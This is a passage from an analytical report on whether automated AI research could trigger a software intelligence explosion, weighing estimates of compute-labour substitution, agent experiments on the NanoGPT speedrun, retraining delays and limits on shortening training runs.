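where T is training compute and x reflects how much researchers can learn from smaller tests. If a test a thousandth the size of the full training run is just as informative, x is 1,000. Each such experiment becomes more expensive as T rises, which adds a term to the equation:

ln(E/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + (1−σ) × ln(T)

Adding training compute as a control lowered the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) from 2.58 to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, the inputs are perfect complements, so extra researchers are useless without extra near-frontier experiments.

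The difference matters because σ determines which condition an explosion has to meet. Whitfill and Wu's conditions, converted to the notation of the previous section, are:

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β. Labour can eventually do without more compute, so compute's weight drops out.
- If σ is exactly 1, λα must exceed β, which is the familiar condition that r is above 1.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

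Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any automation. If they are right, an elasticity below 1 rules out a software intelligence explosion in their model. But they define an explosion as growth without limit, so this result does not rule out a large temporary speed-up.

One control can reverse the result because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute even as its price fell, which is what buyers do when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one, in this case labor. But training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spend a larger share on an input as it gets more expensive, they probably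 have no good replacement for it.

The reversal survives most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, though not all of them.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative prices predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

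Whitfill and Wu describe all the results as qualitatively similar. But the estimate of 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold, though its margin of error includes 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out that the inputs are complements.

A more serious problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. According to a news report, OpenAI spent one third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, calculating research compute (E) as one third of training compute (T).

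The estimate cited at the start of this report, that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs at OpenAI in 2024, implies a very different ratio from the 1:3 that Whitfill and Wu used. This error matters only if the true ratio changed over time, because a constant error of any size is absorbed into the constant in the equation. By using 1:3 throughout, Whitfill and Wu assumed that no company's number of near-frontier experiments ever rose or fell, even though they were trying to estimate how companies adjust that number.

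Assuming that E is T/3 also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, because ln(E/L) becomes ln(T) − ln(L) − ln(3). The control for T therefore explains much of the outcome by construction, and the estimate of σ depends only on how the number of employees moved with relative prices. For σ to be 1 instead of −0.10, the true ratio of research to training compute would have had to slightly more than double whenever wages doubled relative to the price of compute, for a given size of training run. There is too little public data to rule this out. Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong".

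The figure of 2.58 is not a sound measurement of σ either. It reflects how training compute per employee rose as chips became cheaper, and companies had reasons to enlarge their training runs that had nothing to do with replacing researchers. The paper is more useful for showing that the answer depends on whether researchers simply need compute or need to run experiments close in size to the largest models.

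### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

Davidson's most important reply to the objection is that experiments need less compute as software improves. If a company can train the same model with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments with models of that capability on the same chips, and it can also run more AI researchers. Both inputs then grow on fixed hardware, and under the CES function, doubling both inputs doubles effort whatever the value of σ. If software improvements reduce the compute needed for experiments and for AI researchers equally, acceleration requires only that λ exceed β. Davidson and Houlden's values, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, easily meet that condition.

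The reply fails if useful experiments have to stay close to the frontier. Better software makes experiments and full training runs more effective by the same factor, so the ratio E/T and the number of near-frontier experiments stay the same. A company could avoid this limit by keeping its models equally capable and training them with less and less compute. But the case for an r above 1 relies heavily on AI researchers becoming more capable, and the company would give up that gain.

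In his Forethought note, Davidson argues from history that near-frontier experiments cannot be essential to progress. Over the past ten years, he writes, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of near-frontier size. Progress should have slowed down if it depended on those experiments, but it did not.

The argument counts against Whitfill and Wu's estimate taken literally. If researchers and near-frontier experiments were perfect complements, and the number of those experiments did not grow, the researchers that AI companies hired in those years would have added nothing to software progress. The argument is weaker against milder versions of the objection. A leading company can keep its own number of near-frontier experiments steady by buying chips faster than the rest of the world, and the world total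 would not show this.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies to Davidson that total compute for experiments also rose enormously, even if each experiment was smaller relative to the frontier. A test on dozens or hundreds of Nvidia H100 chips may be small next to a full training run, but it uses far more compute than researchers had a few years earlier. Tests of that size may be large enough to identify promising methods without constant near-frontier runs. On fixed hardware, these "small" tests would stop growing, which has not happened in the past decade.

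Past discoveries give some idea of how much compute a new method takes. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with only eight H100 chips. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the 36 needed almost no compute, because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently and could be checked without training a whole model.

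These figures are evidence against the idea that every advance needs a near-frontier experiment. But they leave out failed experiments, unpublished work at the leading companies, and many of the later tests that showed a method still worked in larger models. On the other hand, Barnett notes that researchers with plenty of chips probably used more than they needed, so with fewer chips they would have run smaller tests and stopped them sooner.

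Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop in 2028.

If this growth reflects a real need, each year's worth of software progress multiplies the compute needed to test the next innovation by 2.5. Five orders of magnitude of software progress, about ten years' worth at the recent rate, would then raise the compute needed about ten-thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Davidson and Houlden suppose that a company also uses 10²⁸ FLOP to train the first AI that can automate its research. But if researchers used larger experiments only because they had more chips, software progress would not necessarily make innovations require more compute to test.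 Barnett's data do not show which explanation is correct.

Davidson also expects researchers to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. Chan and colleagues agree that some extrapolation from very small models already works and that further research could improve it, but they judge the evidence on experiment compute to be mixed. One reason, given by a researcher in the Forethought interviews, is that some techniques fail in small models but work in large ones. The researcher suggested choosing the smallest scale that still gives enough information.

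Even good extrapolation may bring only a temporary gain. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, a fixed improvement in extrapolation makes every experiment more informative but does not change the condition for an explosion. The number of near-frontier experiments that fixed hardware can support would keep growing only if AIs doing research could keep learning as much from smaller and smaller fractions of a full training run. Past innovations do not show whether AIs could do this, because people made nearly all of them.

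### Better researchers and other ways around the shortage

Economists' estimates of ρ come mostly from changes in the number of workers. A software intelligence explosion would also make researchers smarter and faster, and Davidson argues that a shortage of compute would limit the gains from these improvements less than the gains from adding workers. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than as good as the median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. Better judgement in choosing and interpreting experiments accounted for a factor of about 3.25.

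If these guesses are roughly right, good researchers get far more out of a given number of chips than average ones do, which supports Davidson's point about cleverness. But real companies already employ many of their best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that bringing everyone up to the top level would yield a gain of only 2.5, which is below even a ceiling of 6. The survey cannot show how much more a researcher far better than any human would achieve, and its sample was small, with only eight respondents, all acquaintances of the people asking.

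A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast with the same total compute has a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought. To estimate the effect, Kokotajlo and Lifland used an informal poll of six AI safety researchers about how fast their work would go with a tenth of the compute. The median answer was 60% of the current speed, and individual answers ranged from 20% to no slowdown. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that work on the largest models would slow more, to 40% of its current speed.

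Extending that guess to a thirtieth of the compute gives 22%, so researchers who think 30 times as fast would make progress about 7 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's equation gives a similar factor of 5.5. Both estimates suggest that a shortage of compute would cancel most of the benefit of faster thinking but still leave a large speed-up.

Davidson next argues that AI research can progress by several routes. In a CES function with negative ρ, the scarcest input sets the limit. But if companies can choose between methods, they will favour whichever makes the best use of abundant labour. They could improve the software tools around a model, produce better training data, or fine-tune many specialised models. One of the interviewed researchers said that fine-tuning used only a small fraction of compute and that a lack of talent limited it more than a lack of chips.

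This is a good reason to expect some progress to continue during a chip shortage, but a weaker reason to expect acceleration, since a route that needs little compute may also run out of improvements quickly. At least one such route would have to lead all the way to much more capable AI. Some of these routes are also starting to need more compute. Barnett notes that companies are using more and more of it on reinforcement learning, one of the later stages of training.

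Davidson is also right that economists' estimates are an unreliable basis for forecasts about AI. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find that labour and capital replace each other more easily, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around the input they have most of. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks, as Davidson suggests, but they would still need experiments to find out which new ways of working were better. If the CES formula is unreliable so far outside the range of the data, compute could be more or less of a constraint than the formula implies.

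Davidson prefers a range for ρ of −0.2 to 0, mainly because, after discussions with AI researchers, he considers a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 doubtful. The five interviewed researchers gave more cautious answers, with a geometric mean of about 5 according to Kokotajlo and Lifland. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this figure to allow for the part of AI progress that comes from more compute. With equal weights, a 900-fold increase in labour gives a factor of 5 at ρ = −0.4 and 10 at ρ = −0.2. The interviews therefore suggest a value at the bottom of Davidson's range or below it, but they are weak evidence because they consist of five guesses about a hypothetical company.

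Davidson concludes that compute probably would not block a software intelligence explosion in its early stages but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude of progress. He defines such an explosion as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in less than a year, without new hardware. He puts the chance of one happening despite the limits on compute at 10–40%.

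Software has recently improved about 3.2-fold a year, so meeting this definition would require it to average about ten times its recent pace for a whole year. A ceiling of 6 on the speed-up rules this out. At ρ = −0.2, labour would have to grow a thousandfold to reach the required pace, even before improvements became harder to find. The upper part of his range therefore depends on ρ being very close to 0, or on experiments needing much less compute as software improves.

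### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Companies have increased labour, experiment compute and training compute at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects in past data. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to separate them. A company could randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group improves the software. Researchers could also test how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu also plan to run randomised trials.

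The differences in budget would have to be large. With equal weights and λ at 0.6, a tenfold cut in compute reduces the pace of progress to 50% if ρ is 0 and to 43% if ρ is −0.4, and a trial with a few dozen people could easily fail to tell these two results apart. A test with AI agents as the researchers could distinguish these values much more clearly. A company could set teams of agents the same task, such as reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability, and give some teams a thousand times as much labour as others but the same experiment compute. Ignoring crowding, the larger teams would progress about 5 times as fast if ρ is −0.4, 10 times if it is −0.2 and 32 times if it is 0.

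Crowding would reduce all three figures and could be mistaken for a shortage of compute. To measure crowding separately, the company would have to give additional teams ten times as much of both inputs. The CES formula implies that their effort rises tenfold whatever the value of ρ, so any shortfall in their progress would come from crowding.

To settle the dispute over near-frontier experiments, the company would also have to limit the size of each test. It could cap tests at a tenth of the compute of a full training run for some teams, and at a hundredth or a thousandth for others. It would then try each team's best methods at full size. Repeating the trial with more capable AI researchers would show whether they could learn as much from smaller tests as their predecessors did from larger ones. A software intelligence explosion would require this if experiments had to stay near the frontier.

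Very few organisations could run this trial because, as Ho and Whitfill point out, testing a method at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run. Company records would be a cheaper source of evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory. Several years of these figures would let researchers replace Whitfill and Wu's assumed 1:3 ratio with a measured one.

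## Limits on compute for running AI researchers

Automated researchers use chips even when they aren't running experiments, because their reasoning takes computation. If the stock of chips is fixed, how much this limits progress depends on how many copies the chips can run and how much useful research each extra copy adds.

### Counting AI researchers

The number of copies that a company can run at once is

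copies = K / compute per copy

where K is the inference compute it gives to research, in FLOP per second. A language model performs about two FLOP for each parameter, or weight, that it uses to produce a token, so

compute per copy = 2 × parameters used per token × tokens per second

OpenAI's chips provide a realistic example. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the company's capacity as about 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Suppose that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, and can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly like an Nvidia H100. Suppose also that the chips reach a tenth of that speed when generating text, because they spend much of their time moving data. The other figures in the table are also illustrative.

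| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All chips | 1.9 gigawatts / 1.4 kilowatts | 1.36 million |
| Chips for AI researchers | A tenth of the total | 136,000 |
| Inference compute, K | 136,000 × 10¹⁵ × 10% | 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Compute per copy | 2 × 200 billion parameters × 50 tokens per second | 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second |
| Copies | K / compute per copy | 680,000 |

OpenAI's spending figures suggest a much smaller workforce. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000. The average was therefore at least $3,260. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. Each eight-hour day of agent work therefore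 cost at least $570.

In the table, each copy uses a fifth of a chip, so at $2 per chip-hour its eight-hour day would cost $3.20, about 180 times less than at list prices. If list prices reflected the true cost of the computation, the same 136,000 chips would run fewer than 4,000 copies.

The real number is probably higher, because prices also have to cover training, staff and profit. But the table leaves out a lot of computation. An agent may send its instructions, files and earlier results back through the model many times during one task, and a leading model may use more than 200 billion parameters per token. Any forecast that starts from a count of AI researchers is uncertain by perhaps a factor of 100, even before any assumption about how good the researchers are.

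AI labour is nevertheless cheap for tasks it can do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that, on tasks leading models complete half the time, the models cost roughly 3% as much as people. That percentage has not risen as models have taken on longer tasks.

### More researchers on the same chips

AI already helps fit more copies onto the same chips. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the company's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the low-level code that runs on the chips. This and related improvements by Sol cut the cost of serving users by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on a small helper model that drafts several tokens at a time for the large model to check, which made text generation over 15% more efficient. If both gains applied in full to the example above, 680,000 copies would become about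 980,000.

Chips running at a tenth of their top speed can become at most ten times as productive through better use. Further growth must come from models that need less computation for the same work. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the inference compute needed for a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen 3.2-fold a year, after accounting for better hardware. At that pace, an AI workforce of fixed ability would take almost six years to grow 900-fold on the same chips. A software intelligence explosion would require AI to speed up these efficiency gains.

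A company can also give its AI researchers a larger share of the chips, leaving fewer for experiments. Once AI does all the research, labour is proportional to K. If effort equals L^α × E^(1−α), the best split gives a fraction α of the research chips to AI researchers. If α is 0.5, moving from 5% of the chips to this optimum gives a one-time 2.3-fold increase in effort, which, with crowding, makes progress about 1.6 times as fast.

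Research staff at OpenAI already seem willing to give up some compute for AI agents. When the company asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, losing 30% of experiment compute slows progress by about 10%, which implies that the agents made research only about 11% faster. That is far below the gains that staff at AI companies report when asked directly, though answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence either way.

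### A few costly models or many cheap ones

OpenAI sells its small model, Luna, for 80% less than Sol. If prices track compute, a company can run five Lunas in place of each Sol. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, progress is 1.6 times as fast with five times as many researchers, or with researchers who think 2.6 times as fast. The company should choose Sol if one copy does as much as a Luna sped up 2.6 times.

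For tasks with answers that are easy to check, many attempts by a weaker model that uses less compute can be better than one attempt by a stronger model. If Luna solves a problem one time in five and Sol three times in five, five independent attempts by Luna have a 67% chance of producing at least one solution, against 60% for one attempt by Sol. If Luna solves a harder problem only one time in fifty, five attempts have a 10% chance of success. The extra attempts are also much less useful if identifying the right one requires an experiment that uses a lot of compute. Letting a model reason for longer involves the same trade-off, since each copy does better work but finishes fewer tasks.

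A company can also reduce the compute needed to run each copy by using more compute in training. A small model that trains for much longer, or learns from the outputs of a large one, can match a model that needs more compute to run. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute cuts inference compute roughly tenfold. This reduces total compute only if the company runs the model enough for the inference savings to exceed the extra training compute.

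Some work can't be done by AI copies that take little compute to run, however many there are. Tadepalli objects that the standard equation treats enough weak researchers as a substitute for any strong one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates the tasks that AI can do from those it cannot.

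### Why cheaper AI and more capable AI are both necessary

In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and progress in AI can increase both capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is AI's output per unit of compute on those tasks, so it rises when AI does a task better or uses less compute to do it.

Both depend on A, which here stands for the general level of AI technology. The share of tasks that only people can do is A^(−μ), so a larger μ (mu) means AI takes over the remaining work faster. Efficiency is proportional to A^η, so a larger η (eta) means each advance in technology adds more to the research labour the chips supply. K and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Crowding (λ) and the growing difficulty of finding improvements (β) work as in the law of motion above. The elasticity σ now measures how well extra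 output on one task makes up for a shortage on another, and Tadepalli assumes it is below 1.

Progress accelerates by itself, and keeps doing so, only if both of these conditions hold:

- Efficiency: λη > β. The labour supplied by the chips grows fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research.
- Capability: λμ > (1−σ)β. The share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough to stop those tasks from holding back the rest.

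The table shows total research output as a multiple of what the human staff could produce alone, calculated with his formula and his central value of σ, 0.61.

| Labour supplied by the chips, relative to human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 210 | 960 |
| 100,000 times | 5.9 | 350 | 39,000 |

When AI can do half the research tasks, output never reaches six times the human level, however efficient the AI becomes, because the same people still have to do the other half and research cannot advance without it. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slowest-improving part of a process comes to limit the whole.

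Greater capability without greater efficiency cannot sustain a software-driven intelligence explosion, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. If the chips supply ten times as much labour as the human staff, total labour stays at eleven times the human level, however many tasks the AIs can do. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. Without efficiency gains, the population is fixed, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

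### Tadepalli's estimates

Dividing each condition by its right-hand side gives a return, which must exceed 1. The efficiency returns, λη/β, have the same form as r. Tadepalli estimates both returns from past growth rates, then draws 200,000 random combinations of inputs from the ranges he considers plausible.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
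| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The exercise shows more clearly that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it has the lower returns in 80% of the draws.

The efficiency figure of 1.07 is the ratio of the logarithms of two yearly growth factors, 2.5 for efficiency and 2.4 for research staff. It depends heavily on how the evidence is combined. Half the weight goes to the inference estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, and a sixth to each of three estimates of training efficiency. One of those three counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, which come to about 9% a year. Leaving it out raises the figure to 1.26, while counting the growth of experiment compute as well as staff lowers it to 0.80.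 Either choice changes the figure by more than the 0.07 that separates it from the threshold of 1.

The capability figure looks more reliable. It is based on METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. To estimate the share of research that models can automate at a given horizon, he uses the split of working hours between short and long tasks in METR's test suite. He infers that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Only 15 of the tasks behind that inference take people more than four hours, so it may not hold for projects that last weeks.

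METR's horizons may also overstate AI's abilities. Ord reports that METR designs them to show a model's best performance regardless of cost, so a task can count as automated even if it uses a great deal of compute. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of OpenAI's real research tasks that agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Still, with the other inputs unchanged, the horizons' doubling time would have to rise to about 450 days before the capability returns fell to 1.

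Even if both conditions were met, an explosion would not be guaranteed, because compute for training or experiments could still run short. The model also leaves out some reasons to expect an explosion. It does not include full automation, and it represents an AI with better research judgement than any human only as a more efficient worker on the tasks that need judgement.

### Does more spending on agents buy more progress?

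Tadepalli had to infer how much research AI can do. METR (2026) tested this on one small problem, the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, contestants try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR wanted to find the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than AI. It estimated that a further 1% speed-up would take people about 16 hours of work, at a cost of about $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. This cost had stayed surprisingly steady while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

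It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on a record from March 2026. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no improvements that held up when retested. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. They were better value than people only at budgets below their expenditure horizons, which were $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

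The newer models' gains continued as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount. Going from $2,000 to $4,000 brought about as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000. Human gains over this range rose in proportion to spending. METR compares the agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They clear the easy fruit quickly, and a second team of the same height finds little left. If AI research generally works this way, running ten times as many copies of a model adds much less than ten times the labour, and a company needs more capable models to find new improvements.

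Cheaper inference would also have made little difference to these runs. In most of them, experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost, so halving the price of inference would have cut the total by only 5–15%. METR attributes this partly to its set-up, which gave each agent constant access to 32 chips. The two contestants had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one said that ideas, not compute, had limited their progress.

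The dollar figures are rough. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only the changes that produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as mostly "fiddling with knobs". However, the agents started from a record that already included improvements made by AI, which had probably used up some of the easy gains.

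METR tested agents working alone, so its results do not show how much agents help a person who chooses the ideas and discards the bad ones. OpenAI's researchers mostly use agents in this second way. OpenAI found that in the first half of 2026, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI has also released stronger models since METR's test. If a future model kept up with people at every budget, it would have no expenditure horizon, and METR notes that reaching this point across all leading AI research would meet many definitions of automation.

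## The time needed to train each new model

The equations for the feedback loop treat every software improvement as an immediate gain in research labour. That is realistic for a better prompt or faster code for running models, which a company can start using within days. But a better training method adds research labour only after the company has trained a new model with it, and Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more.

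At the pace that full automation might bring, software could improve a lot during a three-month training run. The median guess of an eightfold jump implies that software would at first double every 11.4 days. Even if the AI researchers never improved, and each doubling took 19% longer than the last, software would double about five times during the run. If the engineers had fixed the training method at the start, the finished model would not benefit from any of those doublings.

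A company can reduce this delay by using part of its progress to shorten the run. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given capability, the company can train for the usual three months and get a stronger model, or it can match its previous model in six weeks on the same chips.

### How much retraining slows acceleration

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson models AI progress as a two-step cycle in which researchers improve the software and the company then trains a new model with it. The whole cycle becomes twice as fast only if both steps do.

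Suppose software has to double five times before researchers find improvements twice as fast. The company then needs a sixth doubling just to halve the length of the training run, so acceleration takes 20% longer. If a single doubling were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the number to two, and acceleration would take twice as long. Retraining therefore causes the largest proportional delay in the most explosive scenarios, but it never turns acceleration into a slowdown.

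The number of doublings needed without retraining, N, follows from the returns to software research:

N = 1 / (p × (1 − 1/r))

With p at 0.3, Davidson's N of 5 corresponds to an r of about 3. The later median r of 1.2 gives an N of 20, which retraining raises to 21. That is a delay of only 5%, but at this r acceleration is already very slow without retraining.

The proportional delay is 1/N, or p × (1 − 1/r), so it cannot exceed p. Davidson and Houlden consider values of p up to 0.6, which limits the delay to 60%. For one doubling to become two, p would have to be at least 1, which is outside their range.

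When Davidson and Houlden add retraining to their simulations, the results barely change. The probability of compressing at least three years of AI progress into one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without it. For ten years of progress, the probabilities are 19% and 17%. This is partly because retraining also softens slowdowns in the simulations. When progress slows, a company can let its training runs grow longer again and use the extra time to train stronger models. The estimate of the initial jump already allows for training time, so both versions start at the same pace. The comparison shows how retraining affects later acceleration, but not how much it reduces the initial jump.

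*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a more general model in which current progress depends on AI from an earlier time. In this model too, the delay affects how quickly self-sustaining acceleration becomes visible, and the delay itself becomes a limit as research gets faster.

### If research speeds up before runs get shorter

Davidson also built two spreadsheet models, which show a much larger delay. Both begin just after a company has used 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days to train an AI that can do all its research. By then, algorithms are improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. In one spreadsheet, every new algorithm immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In the other, the company uses half its compute for research and half for retraining, and its AI researchers improve only as the retraining proceeds.

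The table gives the number of months until software becomes infinite in each model, a convenient endpoint for comparing the two. Davidson also varied the starting speed, so software initially doubles every 1.4 months in the top row and every half month in the bottom row.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
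|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not calculated |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take at least 3 times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it lasts 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion would probably not finish within ten months unless training runs had already become much shorter or AI could improve a lot without retraining.

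The simple analysis finds a delay of only 20% because it assumes that training runs have been getting shorter in step with faster research. By the time research was ten times as fast, a 100-day run would have shrunk to 10 days. The spreadsheets combine the faster research with a run of the old length, so the company first has to shorten its runs to catch up. The right model therefore depends on how suddenly automation arrives and whether companies shorten their runs in preparation.

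So far there is little sign that training runs have become shorter. METR found that progress at Anthropic had become almost twice as fast since October 2025, yet Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still put training runs at three months or more. But their figure comes from a 2025 estimate, and companies rarely publish how long their runs take.

### Training the same model continually

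The company in the retraining spreadsheet keeps training the same model with the best algorithms it has each day, rather than starting again from random weights. The model's effective training compute is the running total of each day's FLOP multiplied by that day's software efficiency.

The first run used 10²⁷ FLOP a day, so half of that compute supplies 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a day. With the original algorithms, 200 days of training would double the total from 1 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But by day 60 each new FLOP is as effective as four original ones, and this ratio keeps rising. The effective total reaches 1.6 × 10²⁹ after 60 days, 2.5 × 10²⁹ after 100 days and 1.3 × 10³⁰ after 200 days, or 13 times the starting amount. (The note's text gives 100 times, which does not match its own table.) Progress is slow at first because a few weeks of extra training add little to a 100-day run. Then the more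 productive researchers find better algorithms, which make the next day's training more effective.

The calculation assumes that new training can always build on the old weights. But a new algorithm may require a model with a different structure, which engineers may have to train from scratch. This matters most early on, because once algorithms are 20 times as efficient as at the start, half of the chips could repeat the entire original run in ten days.

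### How short a training run can get

A twofold efficiency gain can halve the length of a training run only if the chips stay equally efficient in the shorter run. This is difficult partly because a model learns in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, work out how to change the weights so that the model predicts the text better, and make the change. The next step has to begin with the new weights, so extra chips cannot carry out all the steps at once.

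Extra chips can help by processing a larger batch in each step, because a larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how the weights should change. A run then needs fewer steps. But once the estimate is good enough, making it better hardly helps. Researchers call the batch size at which the gains start to fade the critical batch size. A standard approximation is

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

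The table shows what the formula implies for a whole run.

| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Steps, relative to the fewest possible | Total compute, relative to the least possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of training steps by 82% and less than doubles the compute. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining steps by only 45% and raises the compute 5.5-fold. With a fixed stock of chips, this second increase would make the run longer.

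Chips also have to move data. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 600 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory, so it stays busy only if it uses each byte many times. When engineers divide a model or a batch among more chips, each chip does less computation for each byte it fetches and has to exchange more results with the others. Every exchange also takes at least a few microseconds, however little data it carries.

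Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a three-month run could become before these problems limited it. With H100s, they found that efficiency would start to fall noticeably at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the chips would spend too long moving data. The delays in each exchange would make runs beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP impossible, however many chips a company had. The largest run at the time of publication had used about 10²⁶ FLOP, and at the growth rate then, runs would have reached 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years.

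Their formula for the absolute limit has this form:

largest run ∝ (batch size × run length / (number of layers × delay per operation))²

The limit on training compute grows with roughly the square of the run's length. A run ten times as long has time for ten times as many steps, so the model can learn from ten times as much data. The best model for that much data is also about ten times as large, so the total compute is about a hundred times as great.

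Because the limit scales with the square of a run's length, short runs are also harder. If a company cuts a run to a tenth of its length, its chips do a tenth of the computation, but the limit falls to a hundredth. Suppose a run starts at 10²⁸ FLOP over 90 days, and the company shortens it without adding chips. Applying the square rule to each limit that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated gives the following minimum lengths.

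| What happens at the limit | Largest 90-day run | Shortest run on the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data makes H100s noticeably less efficient | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 45 days |
| Delays make any similar chips less efficient | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 7 hours |
| Delays rule out any shorter run | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP | 1 hour |

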